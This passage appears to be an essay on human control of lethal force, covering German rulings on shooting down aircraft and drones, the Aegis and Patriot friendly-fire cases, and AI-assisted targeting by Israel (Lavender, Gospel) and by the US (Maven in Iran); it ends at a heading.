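The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) rested on two separate grounds. The first was human dignity, which Article 1 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, makes inviolable. Parliament may limit the right to life, but it may not authorise the state to treat a person as a mere object. Passengers on a hijacked aircraft are already helpless against the hijackers. The court reasoned that if the state kills them to save people on the ground, it too uses them as a means and denies them the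 value that every human being has.

The judges considered several attempts to avoid this conclusion:

- **Passengers accept the risk when they board.** The court called this "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- **They will die anyway.** A life has the same protection however little of it remains, and officials on the ground can rarely be sure that the passengers are doomed.
- **They have become part of the weapon.** This describes people as things, which is what the constitution forbids.
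- **Citizens may owe the community their lives.** The court left open whether such a duty could ever exist, but the act dealt with crimes that did not threaten the existence of the state.
- **The state must also protect the people on the ground.** It must, but only by constitutional means.

The last argument is the hardest to dismiss, because the people in the targeted building are as innocent as the passengers and there may be many more of them. The court's answer depends on a distinction between killing people and failing to save them, which someone who cares only about the number of deaths will not accept. The court thought the state could shoot if only attackers were on board, because they have created the danger and can end it by turning away, so the state would be treating them as responsible for their own actions. The legal scholar Lepsius wrote that the act raised the question of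 whether security may override the life of individuals, and that the court's answer was "definitely not", but this holds only for innocent people.

Uncertainty strengthened the case against the act. The pilots' association Vereinigung Cockpit told the court that an interceptor can approach a suspicious aircraft only to a limited extent, and that the hijackers' aims would usually remain speculation until the end. The cabin crews' union added that the situation on board could change within seconds, while messages from the cabin had to pass through the cockpit before reaching the ground. The medical helicopter near the White House is a good example of what they feared. But the court would have struck down section 14(3) even if the information had been more reliable, because its reasoning about dignity applies even when the facts are certain.

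The second ground was the constitutional limit on using the armed forces at home. The Basic Law allows soldiers to help the police after a natural disaster or a "particularly grave accident", a term that can include a deliberate attack. The court held that they could not use specifically military weapons in this role. The federal parliament therefore had no power to pass section 14(3), and the provision was void even for an aircraft carrying only hijackers.

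The court also objected to who would decide. When an emergency affects more than one of Germany's federal states, the constitution gives the decision to deploy the armed forces to the "Federal Government", meaning the chancellor and all the ministers together. The act let the defence minister decide if the cabinet could not do so in time. The court observed that in practice the minister would usually decide, and it rejected urgency as a justification. It held that if there was too little time to follow the constitution's procedure, the state generally could not take such measures.

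In September 2008, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal similarly struck down a provision that allowed the defence minister to order a civilian aircraft destroyed. It, too, relied on the right to life and human dignity.

### One minister or the whole cabinet

The German court reconsidered the limits on the armed forces in a case brought by the states of Bavaria and Hesse. The second of the court's two chambers, called senates, wanted to depart from the views of the first. Such disagreements go to the plenary, where the judges of both senates sit together.

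On 3 July 2012 the Federal Constitutional Court (2012) relaxed a limit on the armed forces by allowing them to use military weapons at home, but only as a last resort against an event "on a catastrophic scale" that had already begun. Danger from a crowd of demonstrators would not qualify. DW's *Military means on German soil* (2012) noted that the forces still could not shoot down an airliner controlled by terrorists, though they could fire warning shots to make it land.

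Justice Reinhard Gaier dissented, arguing that the court had in effect amended the constitution. After the 2006 judgment, the government had tried to permit military weapons by constitutional amendment but failed to win the necessary majority, even though the two largest parties were governing together. Gaier thought the judges had now given the government what it could not get through parliament. He saw the separation of soldiers from police as a lesson of German history and thought only a new political majority should revise it.

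However, Gaier agreed with his colleagues that the cabinet as a whole must decide, even in an emergency. It may not delegate that power to one of its members, and parliament may not reassign it. Other articles of the Basic Law make explicit exceptions for imminent danger, but the article that gives the cabinet this power does not, and the judges refused to infer one from the need for effective protection. The second senate therefore struck out the defence minister's emergency power in an order of 20 March 2013, announced in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse* (2013). It upheld the powers to divert aircraft, force them to land and fire warning shots.

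These rulings prohibit predelegation for emergencies that cross state borders, and a fast aircraft can cross one in minutes. A cabinet probably could not meet in time. On 11 September the Pentagon's command centre could not bring Rumsfeld into its conference call until shortly before 10:30, nearly an hour after the building was hit. The German judges prohibited predelegation even though they understood that a cabinet might not be able to meet in time.

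### A minister who said he would do it anyway

The strongest objection to the 2006 judgment is that a government facing such an attack may ignore the ruling. In September 2007 the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, told the magazine *Focus* that he would order an airliner shot down if there were no other way to protect the public. He appealed to an emergency beyond the written law, in which a person breaks a rule to prevent something worse.

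Social Democrats in Jung's own coalition accused him of disregarding the court, and some opposition politicians called for his resignation. The association of fighter-jet crews, which had given evidence in the 2006 case, advised pilots not to obey such an order. German soldiers must refuse an order if carrying it out would be a crime, so a pilot could not safely rely on the minister's willingness to take the blame.

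The court had expressly declined to decide how criminal law should treat someone who ordered or carried out a shoot-down despite the judgment, so judges might later excuse a minister like Jung who had faced an impossible choice. But a minister who can only hope to be excused afterwards has to persuade a pilot, within minutes, to share the risk of prosecution. If the law permitted shoot-downs in advance, the government could plan and train for them and give orders that its officers expected to be lawful. The 2012 decision further limited a minister's options by ruling out unwritten emergency powers over these deployments.

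The prohibition therefore matters in practice even if a minister intends to break it. Officers in New York State did not pass on an order that they had every reason to think lawful, and German officers would have much stronger reason to hesitate. But if a German government did decide to shoot, it would have to improvise, as the Americans did in 2001. No hijacking has tested the rule, so it is unclear whether ministers and officers would obey it.

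### Drones

Germany has since allowed its forces to shoot down aircraft with nobody on board. In its bill to amend the Aviation Security Act, the government cited a clear rise in drone sightings over critical infrastructure since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes*, 2025). Parliament adopted the bill unchanged on 26 February 2026 (Bundestag, *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes*, 2026). The governing conservatives and Social Democrats voted for it, as did the far-right AfD (Reuters, *Germany expands military powers to fight drones*, 2026). The Bundesrat, which represents the states, let it pass on 6 March. Stemmler's *Ernte nach der Drohnenpanik* (2026) dismissed the measure as the product of a panic about Russian attacks that politicians and the media had encouraged.

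When the forces are helping to prevent a particularly grave accident, they may now use weapons or devices such as jammers against drones. According to the bill's explanatory notes, the circumstances must suggest that someone means to use the drone against people or a critical facility, such as a large crowd or a gas terminal, and force must be the only way to stop it. The forces do not first have to observe, warn or redirect the drone.

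The amendment also changed who decides when an emergency affects a single state. Previously the defence minister had to consult the interior minister, which the government considered too slow for drones. Now the state asks for help and the defence ministry decides, rather than the minister personally, so the minister can delegate the decision within the ministry. The interior ministry only has to be told promptly. The government argued that this is constitutional because the Basic Law does not specify who decides in emergencies within one state. It added that powers over individual measures could go to an officer such as the head of the air force.

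These rules cover drones that threaten to cause a disaster. The government considers shooting down a foreign state's military drone in German airspace to be ordinary national defence, which was already lawful. The Bundeswehr's *Rechtslage Inland* (2026), the armed forces' guide to their powers, likewise treats countering military threats inside Germany as part of their main task. The police handle less serious cases. Whoever has to choose between these categories may not know who is flying the drone. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2025), parliament's research service, placed the problem on the border between war and peace and devoted a section to attribution.

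The amendment didn't settle the argument over who should be responsible for drone defence. After a failed drone attack at Leipzig airport, politicians debated whether the armed forces should take it over. *Muss die Bundeswehr die Drohnenabwehr übernehmen?* (Volmer, 2026) reported an expert's view that drones guided through a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed, would overwhelm the police. *Abwehr von Drohnen* (Eikmanns, 2026) described the division of responsibilities that August as still chaotic.

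Some politicians also want to delegate to private companies. When parliament passed the amendment, members asked the government to let operators of critical infrastructure act for themselves, according to Table.Media's *German Bundestag wants to involve critical infrastructure operators more closely* (2026). *Beratungen über Regeln für private Drohnenabwehr* (2026) reported that by September the federal government was discussing new powers with the states.

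Germany may shoot at a drone, but not at an airliner full of passengers, because nobody is on board the drone. In 2006 the court called it "immediately obvious" that force against an unmanned aircraft does not violate human dignity, though it warned that debris could kill people on the ground. The dignity argument does not explain the rest of the change. The armed forces can use military weapons because of the 2012 decision, and the ministry can delegate because the constitution is silent about emergencies within one state.

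The constitution specifies the cabinet's role in emergencies that cross state borders, and the amendment did not change it, even though drones have nobody aboard. In its notes, the government describes simultaneous drone attacks at several places as a possible threat. If those places were in different states, the whole cabinet might have to decide, unless each state could treat the attack on its territory as a separate emergency. The fastest procedure could then be unavailable when it was most needed, and a ministry that had automated its air defences would face the same legal obstacle.

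## Automated air and missile defence: Aegis and Patriot

Since the 1980s, the crews of American warships and missile batteries have been able to leave the decision to fire to a computer. Aegis combines radar, computers and missiles to protect US Navy cruisers and destroyers from air attack. Patriot does similar work on land for the US Army and several allies. Both have automatic modes for attacks that would overwhelm a human crew, and both have destroyed aircraft that posed no threat. The computer was not always at fault, since in the deadliest case its data were correct but the crew believed otherwise.

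### From approving each shot to automatic fire

Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) compares them, drawing on more than 35 years of experience with the system, much of it as an Army psychologist.

| Step | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and classifying an object | Radar and computer | Radar and computer |
| Judging whether it is hostile | The crew, using outside information and the rules of engagement | The crew, if there is time |
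| Firing | Only if an operator authorises it | Automatic unless an operator stops it |
| After launch | An operator can abort the missile in flight | An operator can abort the missile in flight |

The biggest difference between the modes is that if the operator does nothing, the system fires in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode. An operator in automatic mode is a human on the loop, with few opportunities to influence the computer's choices before it fires.

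Aegis has a wider range of settings. In the most manual, the crew selects the target and the weapon, and someone has to turn a key before the missiles can launch. In the most automatic, called Auto-Special, the computer fires at anything that meets criteria the crew has loaded, unless someone blocks it. Crews can also automate smaller steps, such as labelling aircraft. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), one rule on the cruiser Vincennes in July 1988 would have labelled a distant unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if it was flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots, well above the speed of sound.

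Several people and organisations share the decision about how much to leave to the machine. Senior commanders wrote the rules of engagement for the Vincennes, and a standing directive required crews to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", whatever its speed. The captain, Will Rogers, allowed only himself and his tactical action officer to release weapons. With Patriot, engineers program the criteria for recognising a missile, the Army decides how crews should use its modes, and the Air Force controls permission to fire. An officer who switches a battery to automatic puts into effect criteria that other people wrote, perhaps years earlier and for a different enemy.

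When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army officially told crews not to use its automatic mode. Engineers had taken the mode's logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace, where Hawley's early work suggested that the logic could not reliably handle ambiguous cases. Crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for an operator to control step by step. The Army came out of the war confident in the mode and kept using it. Hawley set out the risks in a 1992 paper, but by his own account it had no effect.

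### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

In 1988 the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the American frigate Stark by mistake, killing 37 sailors. Rules of engagement revised after the attack stressed that commanders did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired at a helicopter belonging to the cruiser Vincennes. The ship went after them and opened fire at 06:43 GMT. Four minutes later Iran Air 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, reconstructed what followed from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

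| Time (GMT) | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew did or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft at 900 feet, 47 nautical miles away | An operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 4,000 feet, 40 miles | The ship sends its first warning, on a military frequency |
| 06:50 | 6,160 feet, 34 miles | An operator reports a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used; warnings begin on the civilian distress frequency; one of the ship's guns jams |
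| 06:51 | 7,000 feet, 29 miles | An officer tells the regional commander that the ship will fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turns away; the commander agrees but orders a warning first |
| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet, 20 miles | Rogers holds fire, and the warnings continue |
| 06:53 | Above 11,000 feet, 15 miles | An operator begins reporting that the aircraft is descending; Rogers decides to fire |
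| 06:54 | 13,500 feet, 8 miles, at the moment of impact | Rogers turns the key at 06:54:05; the first missile launches 17 seconds later and hits at 06:54:43 |

All 290 people on board died. The airliner had climbed steadily inside its assigned corridor and had sent only a type of identification code that any aircraft can send. The F-14 code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator had left the device that reads these codes pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship.

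The report of a descent is harder to explain. Navy medical experts thought an operator who was sure he was watching a fighter might have unconsciously fitted the data to that belief. He might also have confused the figures for distance and altitude.

Rogers had little chance to catch the error. The large screens he was watching could not show altitude. He was also fighting the gunboats, and at one point the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and equipment fell to the floor. His air-warfare adviser had the correct altitude on his console but did not check it, because he trusted the colleagues calling out the numbers. About three minutes before the launch, another officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

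Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer alone. Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the crew's mistakes mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was flying straight at the ship and ignoring warnings, and it was low enough to attack even if it was climbing. The captain of the frigate Sides, which tracked the same aircraft from about 18 miles away, judged it no threat, but it wasn't heading for his ship and he wasn't in a gun battle.

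A rule requiring a person to approve each shot would not have saved the passengers, because Rogers turned the key himself after a senior commander had agreed. That commander had no usable data link to the ship, so he could not check what its crew told him.

The inquiry found no negligence and recommended no change to the rules of engagement. The US Department of Defense's copy of the report includes an order to withdraw an administrative censure. Fogarty recommended finding a way to show altitude on the large screens, making the code reader follow the aircraft the operator had selected, and training crews with drones that flew like airliners. Crist promised to correct the directive about aircraft from Iran.

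Crowe first gave the public the crew's version, announcing that the airliner had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* showed that Fogarty's report contradicted him on every point. Leaks from the inquiry had shifted the blame from Aegis to its operators before the report came out, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*.

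The Senate Armed Services Committee held a hearing on the inquiry that September. In 1992, after journalists accused the Navy of a cover-up, Crowe defended the inquiry before the House Armed Services Committee. By then the main issue had shifted from how a crew and a computer should share such a decision to whether the Navy had been honest and where the ship had been, since the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters during the fight with the gunboats.

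### Two Patriot errors in 2003

Fifteen years later, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews made nearly the opposite mistake by trusting incorrect computer classifications. On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

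The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found failures on both the British and American sides. The Patriot computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq might have. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the aircrew did not know about. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the Patriot battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had a limited picture of the surrounding airspace. They had also trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

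American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to the US Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This is more worrying than a finding that the crew had broken the rules, because another crew could follow the same procedures and do the same thing.

Commanders now wanted a second look before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone returned it to "ready". On 2 April, electromagnetic interference made a Patriot radar show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley writes that the officer only wanted them to prepare, but either did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode.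 Because they were, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile in the air, the interceptor's seeker found an American F/A-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Commanders had added the standby setting as a human check, but it failed because the officer using it misunderstood what his order would do. The official investigation found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them.

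### Trained to trust the system

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defence secretary, identified three shortfalls behind the errors. The equipment for telling friend from foe had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. American air defence systems shared too little information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The crews' way of operating was "largely automatic", which suited a heavy missile attack but not this war.

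In 30 days Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights, even a tiny chance of misidentifying each one could lead to disaster. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, even though the batteries shot down only about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. When the computer reported an incoming missile, a crew therefore had much less reason to believe it than the error rate per sortie would suggest.

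Hawley thinks the Army had encouraged this trust. After the 1991 war it cut training and staffed Patriot with less experienced crews, who practised rote drills more than judgement. Hawley calls a system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". Better training might not be enough, because people are bad at monitoring a machine that almost always works. The general who asked for Hawley's help described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

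The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The Army added checks to the firing process and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and Hawley reports that crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events departed from the script.

The Air Force made the strictest change after the F/A-18 incident, barring the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to request permission. No more missiles came during that war, so nobody learned whether the restriction would have led to deaths. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

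Friendly fire also remains a danger at sea. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg, an Aegis ship of the same class as the Vincennes, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected safely, according to Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down*. The Gettysburg belonged to an aircraft carrier's strike group, so its crew routinely had to recognise American jets.

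### The case for automatic fire

Patriot did its main job well in 2003. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Patriot's two errors killed three airmen. In 1991 a single Scud killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks in Saudi Arabia, so the interceptions may well have saved more people than the errors killed. The number saved cannot be estimated reliably, because some of the nine missiles might have hit nobody. The most important comparison for judging the automatic mode is with how many missiles a crew in semi-automatic mode would have stopped, which is also unclear.

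The case for automation is stronger in a large attack, because operators who insist on approving each shot may not keep up when many missiles arrive together. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks such an attack clearly calls for a high level of automation, and he warns that crews can trust a machine too little as well as too much. Warships face similar time pressure. Crowe defended sending an Aegis cruiser to the Gulf because Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles would reach a ship within seconds of launch.

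Automation helps much less with identification. Fogarty observed that naval weapons could reach targets too far away for sensors to identify, and could often react before sensors had identified a target. Automatic fire therefore makes most sense when nearly everything approaching is hostile and there is no time to check. But in Iraq, friendly sorties outnumbered the enemy missiles that Patriot engaged by more than 4,000 to one.

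### What legislatures asked, and when

No legislature appears to have debated these automatic modes before crews began using them. Hawley attributes the important decisions about Patriot to engineers and the Army, and mentions no legislators. Congress had paid for both systems and could have asked about the modes. Their existence was not secret, as that of Eisenhower's instructions had been, but when to use them looked like a technical matter for the services.

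After people died, legislators and the public had to wait for explanations. In Britain, Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, gave Parliament the Tornado findings in a written statement almost 14 months after the crew died. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* later examined why such inquiries took so long. The Tornado investigators had waited for a study of the aircraft's identification equipment and had struggled to get American technical data in a usable format. The British inquiry could send its findings to the American investigators and ask liaison officers to follow up, but it had no power over the Patriot criteria it had criticised.

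White's family and the American public waited longer, because Central Command took more than 20 months to release the findings (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). The public summary did not explain why the batteries had misidentified the jet. The Army was praising Patriot's performance while its investigation of the shoot-down remained secret (Riggs, 2004, *Blue On Blue*). Pentagon officials had sponsored the broader study of Patriot (Defense Science Board, 2005, *DSB Newsletter*), and its full report is classified.

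Nearly every known change came from inside the armed forces. Legislators could learn that an inquiry had recommended more operator control, but they could not easily find out whether a battery was in automatic mode or whether its crew could explain what that meant.

### Did these systems lower the standard of human control?

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that air defence systems have lowered the standard of human control that governments accept. Besides the Vincennes and Patriot cases, they examine the shootdowns of a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine in 2014 and a Ukrainian one over Iran in 2020. They also draw on the *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (2021), which covers systems from several countries.

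Official guidance in 1984 ruled out a Patriot mode with less human control, but the mode became routine after one successful war, apparently without anyone deciding that the reduced control was now acceptable. Hawley says that the Pentagon required "positive human control" of such systems for about 20 years but never clearly defined it, and that developers took it to require little more than "a warm body" at the controls. The Pentagon's later rule on autonomous weapons also exempts supervised defensive systems from its special review. A government that already accepts a nominal supervisor in air defence may find it harder to demand more human control over other weapons.

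The Vincennes fits the argument less well, because people made every important decision and more reliance on the computer might have prevented the disaster. The standard did not fall steadily either. Safeguard was close to autonomous a decade before Patriot entered service, and after the 2003 errors the Air Force imposed tighter human control than Patriot crews had worked under before. Accidents are also a poor guide to how crews supervise these systems on ordinary days, which inquiries don't examine.

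Bode and Watts are therefore most convincing about what militaries came to accept as supervision. It is harder to show that democracies as a whole lowered their standard, because no legislature appears to have set one for these systems.

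## AI-assisted target selection in Gaza and in American operations

Israel and the United States both say that a person approves every strike in which AI helped choose the target. That formally puts a human in the loop, which is stricter than running a Patriot battery in automatic mode. But the software can propose people and buildings to attack much faster than officers can investigate them, so the value of the approval depends on how much an officer can check before giving it.

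### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli army has used at least two such systems in Gaza since Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other sites that militants may be using. The Conversation, summarising Israeli press reports, describes it as generating targets "almost automatically". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said before the war that the army had once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a machine now produced 100 a day.

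+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the Lavender system learned traits shared by known militants, such as their contacts and how often they changed phones, and then scored most of Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how closely they matched. Officers set the score at which someone became a target, and they changed it. A third system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted them when a man marked as a target had gone home.

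The army disputes much of this, both in the IDF reply to the *Guardian* and in statements quoted by The Washington Times (2024).

| | Officers' testimony | The army's account |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A system that at one point marked 37,000 people as suspected militants | A database for cross-checking intelligence; no AI system identifies militants |
| The human check | About 20 seconds by one source's account, mainly to confirm that the target was male | Analysts must verify independently that each target is lawful |
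| Errors | About one name in ten was wrong, and the army knew it | No error rate given |
| Civilians | Up to 15 or 20 deaths acceptable for a junior militant, more than 100 for a senior commander | A separate assessment for each target, and no strike if the expected harm is excessive |

Nobody outside the army can settle the dispute. Fortune (2024) cautioned that the testimony was unverified, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* urges the same caution about any claim that outsiders cannot test against the systems themselves. But the two accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because the army mostly describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. A rule that an analyst must verify each target does not set how long the analyst must spend. The army had also acknowledged in November 2023 that it used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace",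 according to a *New Yorker* article in the AI Incident Database.

Ynet reports that intelligence staff checked a random sample of names and found Lavender right 90% of the time. They then approved it for wide use. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. The officers said some had the same name as a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one, while others were police or rescue workers whose communications resembled those of militants. Checking that the target was a man would have caught almost none of these mistakes. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could have approved the whole list in about five working weeks.

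### Twenty civilians per strike

Even if an officer identifies a militant correctly, someone has to decide how many bystanders the army may kill to reach him. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, found that Israel's military leaders set this limit in advance. Their order, issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October, let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. Officers at that level had never had so much latitude, according to the passage quoted by Political Wire. They could attack ordinary militants at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of waiting until the militants were alone outside.

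The army also removed a limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger in a day, according to Dawn's summary. In November 2023 it halved the number of civilians officers could endanger when attacking low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat, but the rules stayed looser than before the war. The army confirmed to the *Times* that it had changed its rules of engagement. According to JTA, the army said in its defence that it had consistently acted within the law and that Hamas embeds itself among civilians.

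This was predelegation, though under much looser conditions than Eisenhower's. His commanders generally had to try to reach the president before retaliating, whereas Israeli officers could use their authority routinely, even when they could reach their superiors by telephone. The order saved the time senior officers would have spent considering each strike.

The order also made Lavender more useful. Kingsley reported that the army used up much of its list of vetted targets within days and turned to AI to find more. Most of the new targets were presumably junior militants, whom officers could seldom have bombed at home before the order. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* cites Airwars' count of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, all in October 2023. Nobody has shown how many of those strikes began with a software recommendation, so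 the deaths are better evidence of the order's effects than of Lavender's.

### What Israel's institutions reviewed

The order stayed secret for more than 14 months, so the public could not debate it while the bombing was heaviest. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, supervises the army largely through closed subcommittees of its Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee. Some members may have known more than the public, but no public Knesset review of the order or of Lavender is known. Military lawyers advise on targeting and examine individual strikes that may have broken the law. The army does not appear to have published any legal review of the software or of the 20-civilian limit.

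Israel's Supreme Court set a relevant standard in December 2006, when it ruled on the army's policy of killing suspected militants. It refused to ban the practice, but required well-verified information about each person's identity and activity, a judgement on proportionality in each case, and an independent investigation after an attack on a civilian suspected of taking part in hostilities. A 20-second check is hard to reconcile with the first requirement. A general ceiling of 20 civilian deaths is compatible with the second only if officers treated it as a maximum and still asked whether each target justified the expected deaths. No Israeli court appears to have applied the standard to Lavender.

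German judges were able to strike down the shootdown law in 2006, before anyone had used it, because the law was public. Israelis could not have challenged an order they did not know about.

### Maven in Iran

American officials have been more open about their software. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The project now includes the Maven Smart System, built mainly by the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the system combines surveillance from many sources on one map. American forces in the Middle East were drawing on 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition software puts a yellow box around a possible target. The user can then compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen.

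Palantir added Anthropic's language model Claude after the two companies announced a partnership in November 2024. Language models let officers ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war.

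For 2025, public sources mostly record Maven's growth, to more than 20,000 users by May, rather than its part in particular strikes. The evidence for 2026 is much fuller. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, and American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By 8 April the White House counted more than 13,000, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of Central Command, said on 11 March that AI tools sifted data in seconds but that humans still made the final targeting decisions, according to The Independent's *Concerns raised over US military 'using AI' in Iran war* (2026).

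Claude's exact role is less certain. The Decoder relays a *Washington Post* report that Maven with Claude suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. The Brennan Center says the Pentagon was reportedly using AI to assess whether attacks would be legal. But according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. News outlets also reported that the military used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but they did not establish what Claude did there. According to Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), there were reports by July that Maven had a second language model, xAI's Grok.

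Such details can take years to emerge. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 American night raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. During the raid, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the men inside died. The survivor, who lost an arm, said that he and his two friends were farm workers. The military rejected his claim.

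### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, American cruise missiles hit a girls' primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, while Iranian state media reported 182 dead. The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base. Just Security reports that a fence separated it from the base by 2016 and that satellite images showed a painted sports field and public entrances. According to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation summarised by The Decoder, an analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building as military.

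In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the campaign, analysts had probably put the compound on a list compiled over decades. These people thought AI would have been less likely to make the mistake, since an internet search or a comparison of old and new images could have revealed the school. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen quotes sources who said that senior commanders, for the sake of "expediency", bypassed warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date.

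Bloomberg later reported a larger role for Maven. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), people involved in the internal review said Maven recommended the site for attack on the first day and some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts.

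These accounts are largely compatible. People created the false label and left it in place, and Maven then repeated it in a recommendation that looked more current than it was. The commanders bypassed the warnings to fill a target list quickly, which an army without AI might also have done. Maven therefore probably did not cause the original error, though it may explain why nobody caught it.

Central Command has responded by tightening its procedures and using more AI to check its intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This response fits Albergotti's diagnosis and could well flag the next building with a new fence and a sports field, but it also gives officers another automated answer to trust.

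### What Congress was told

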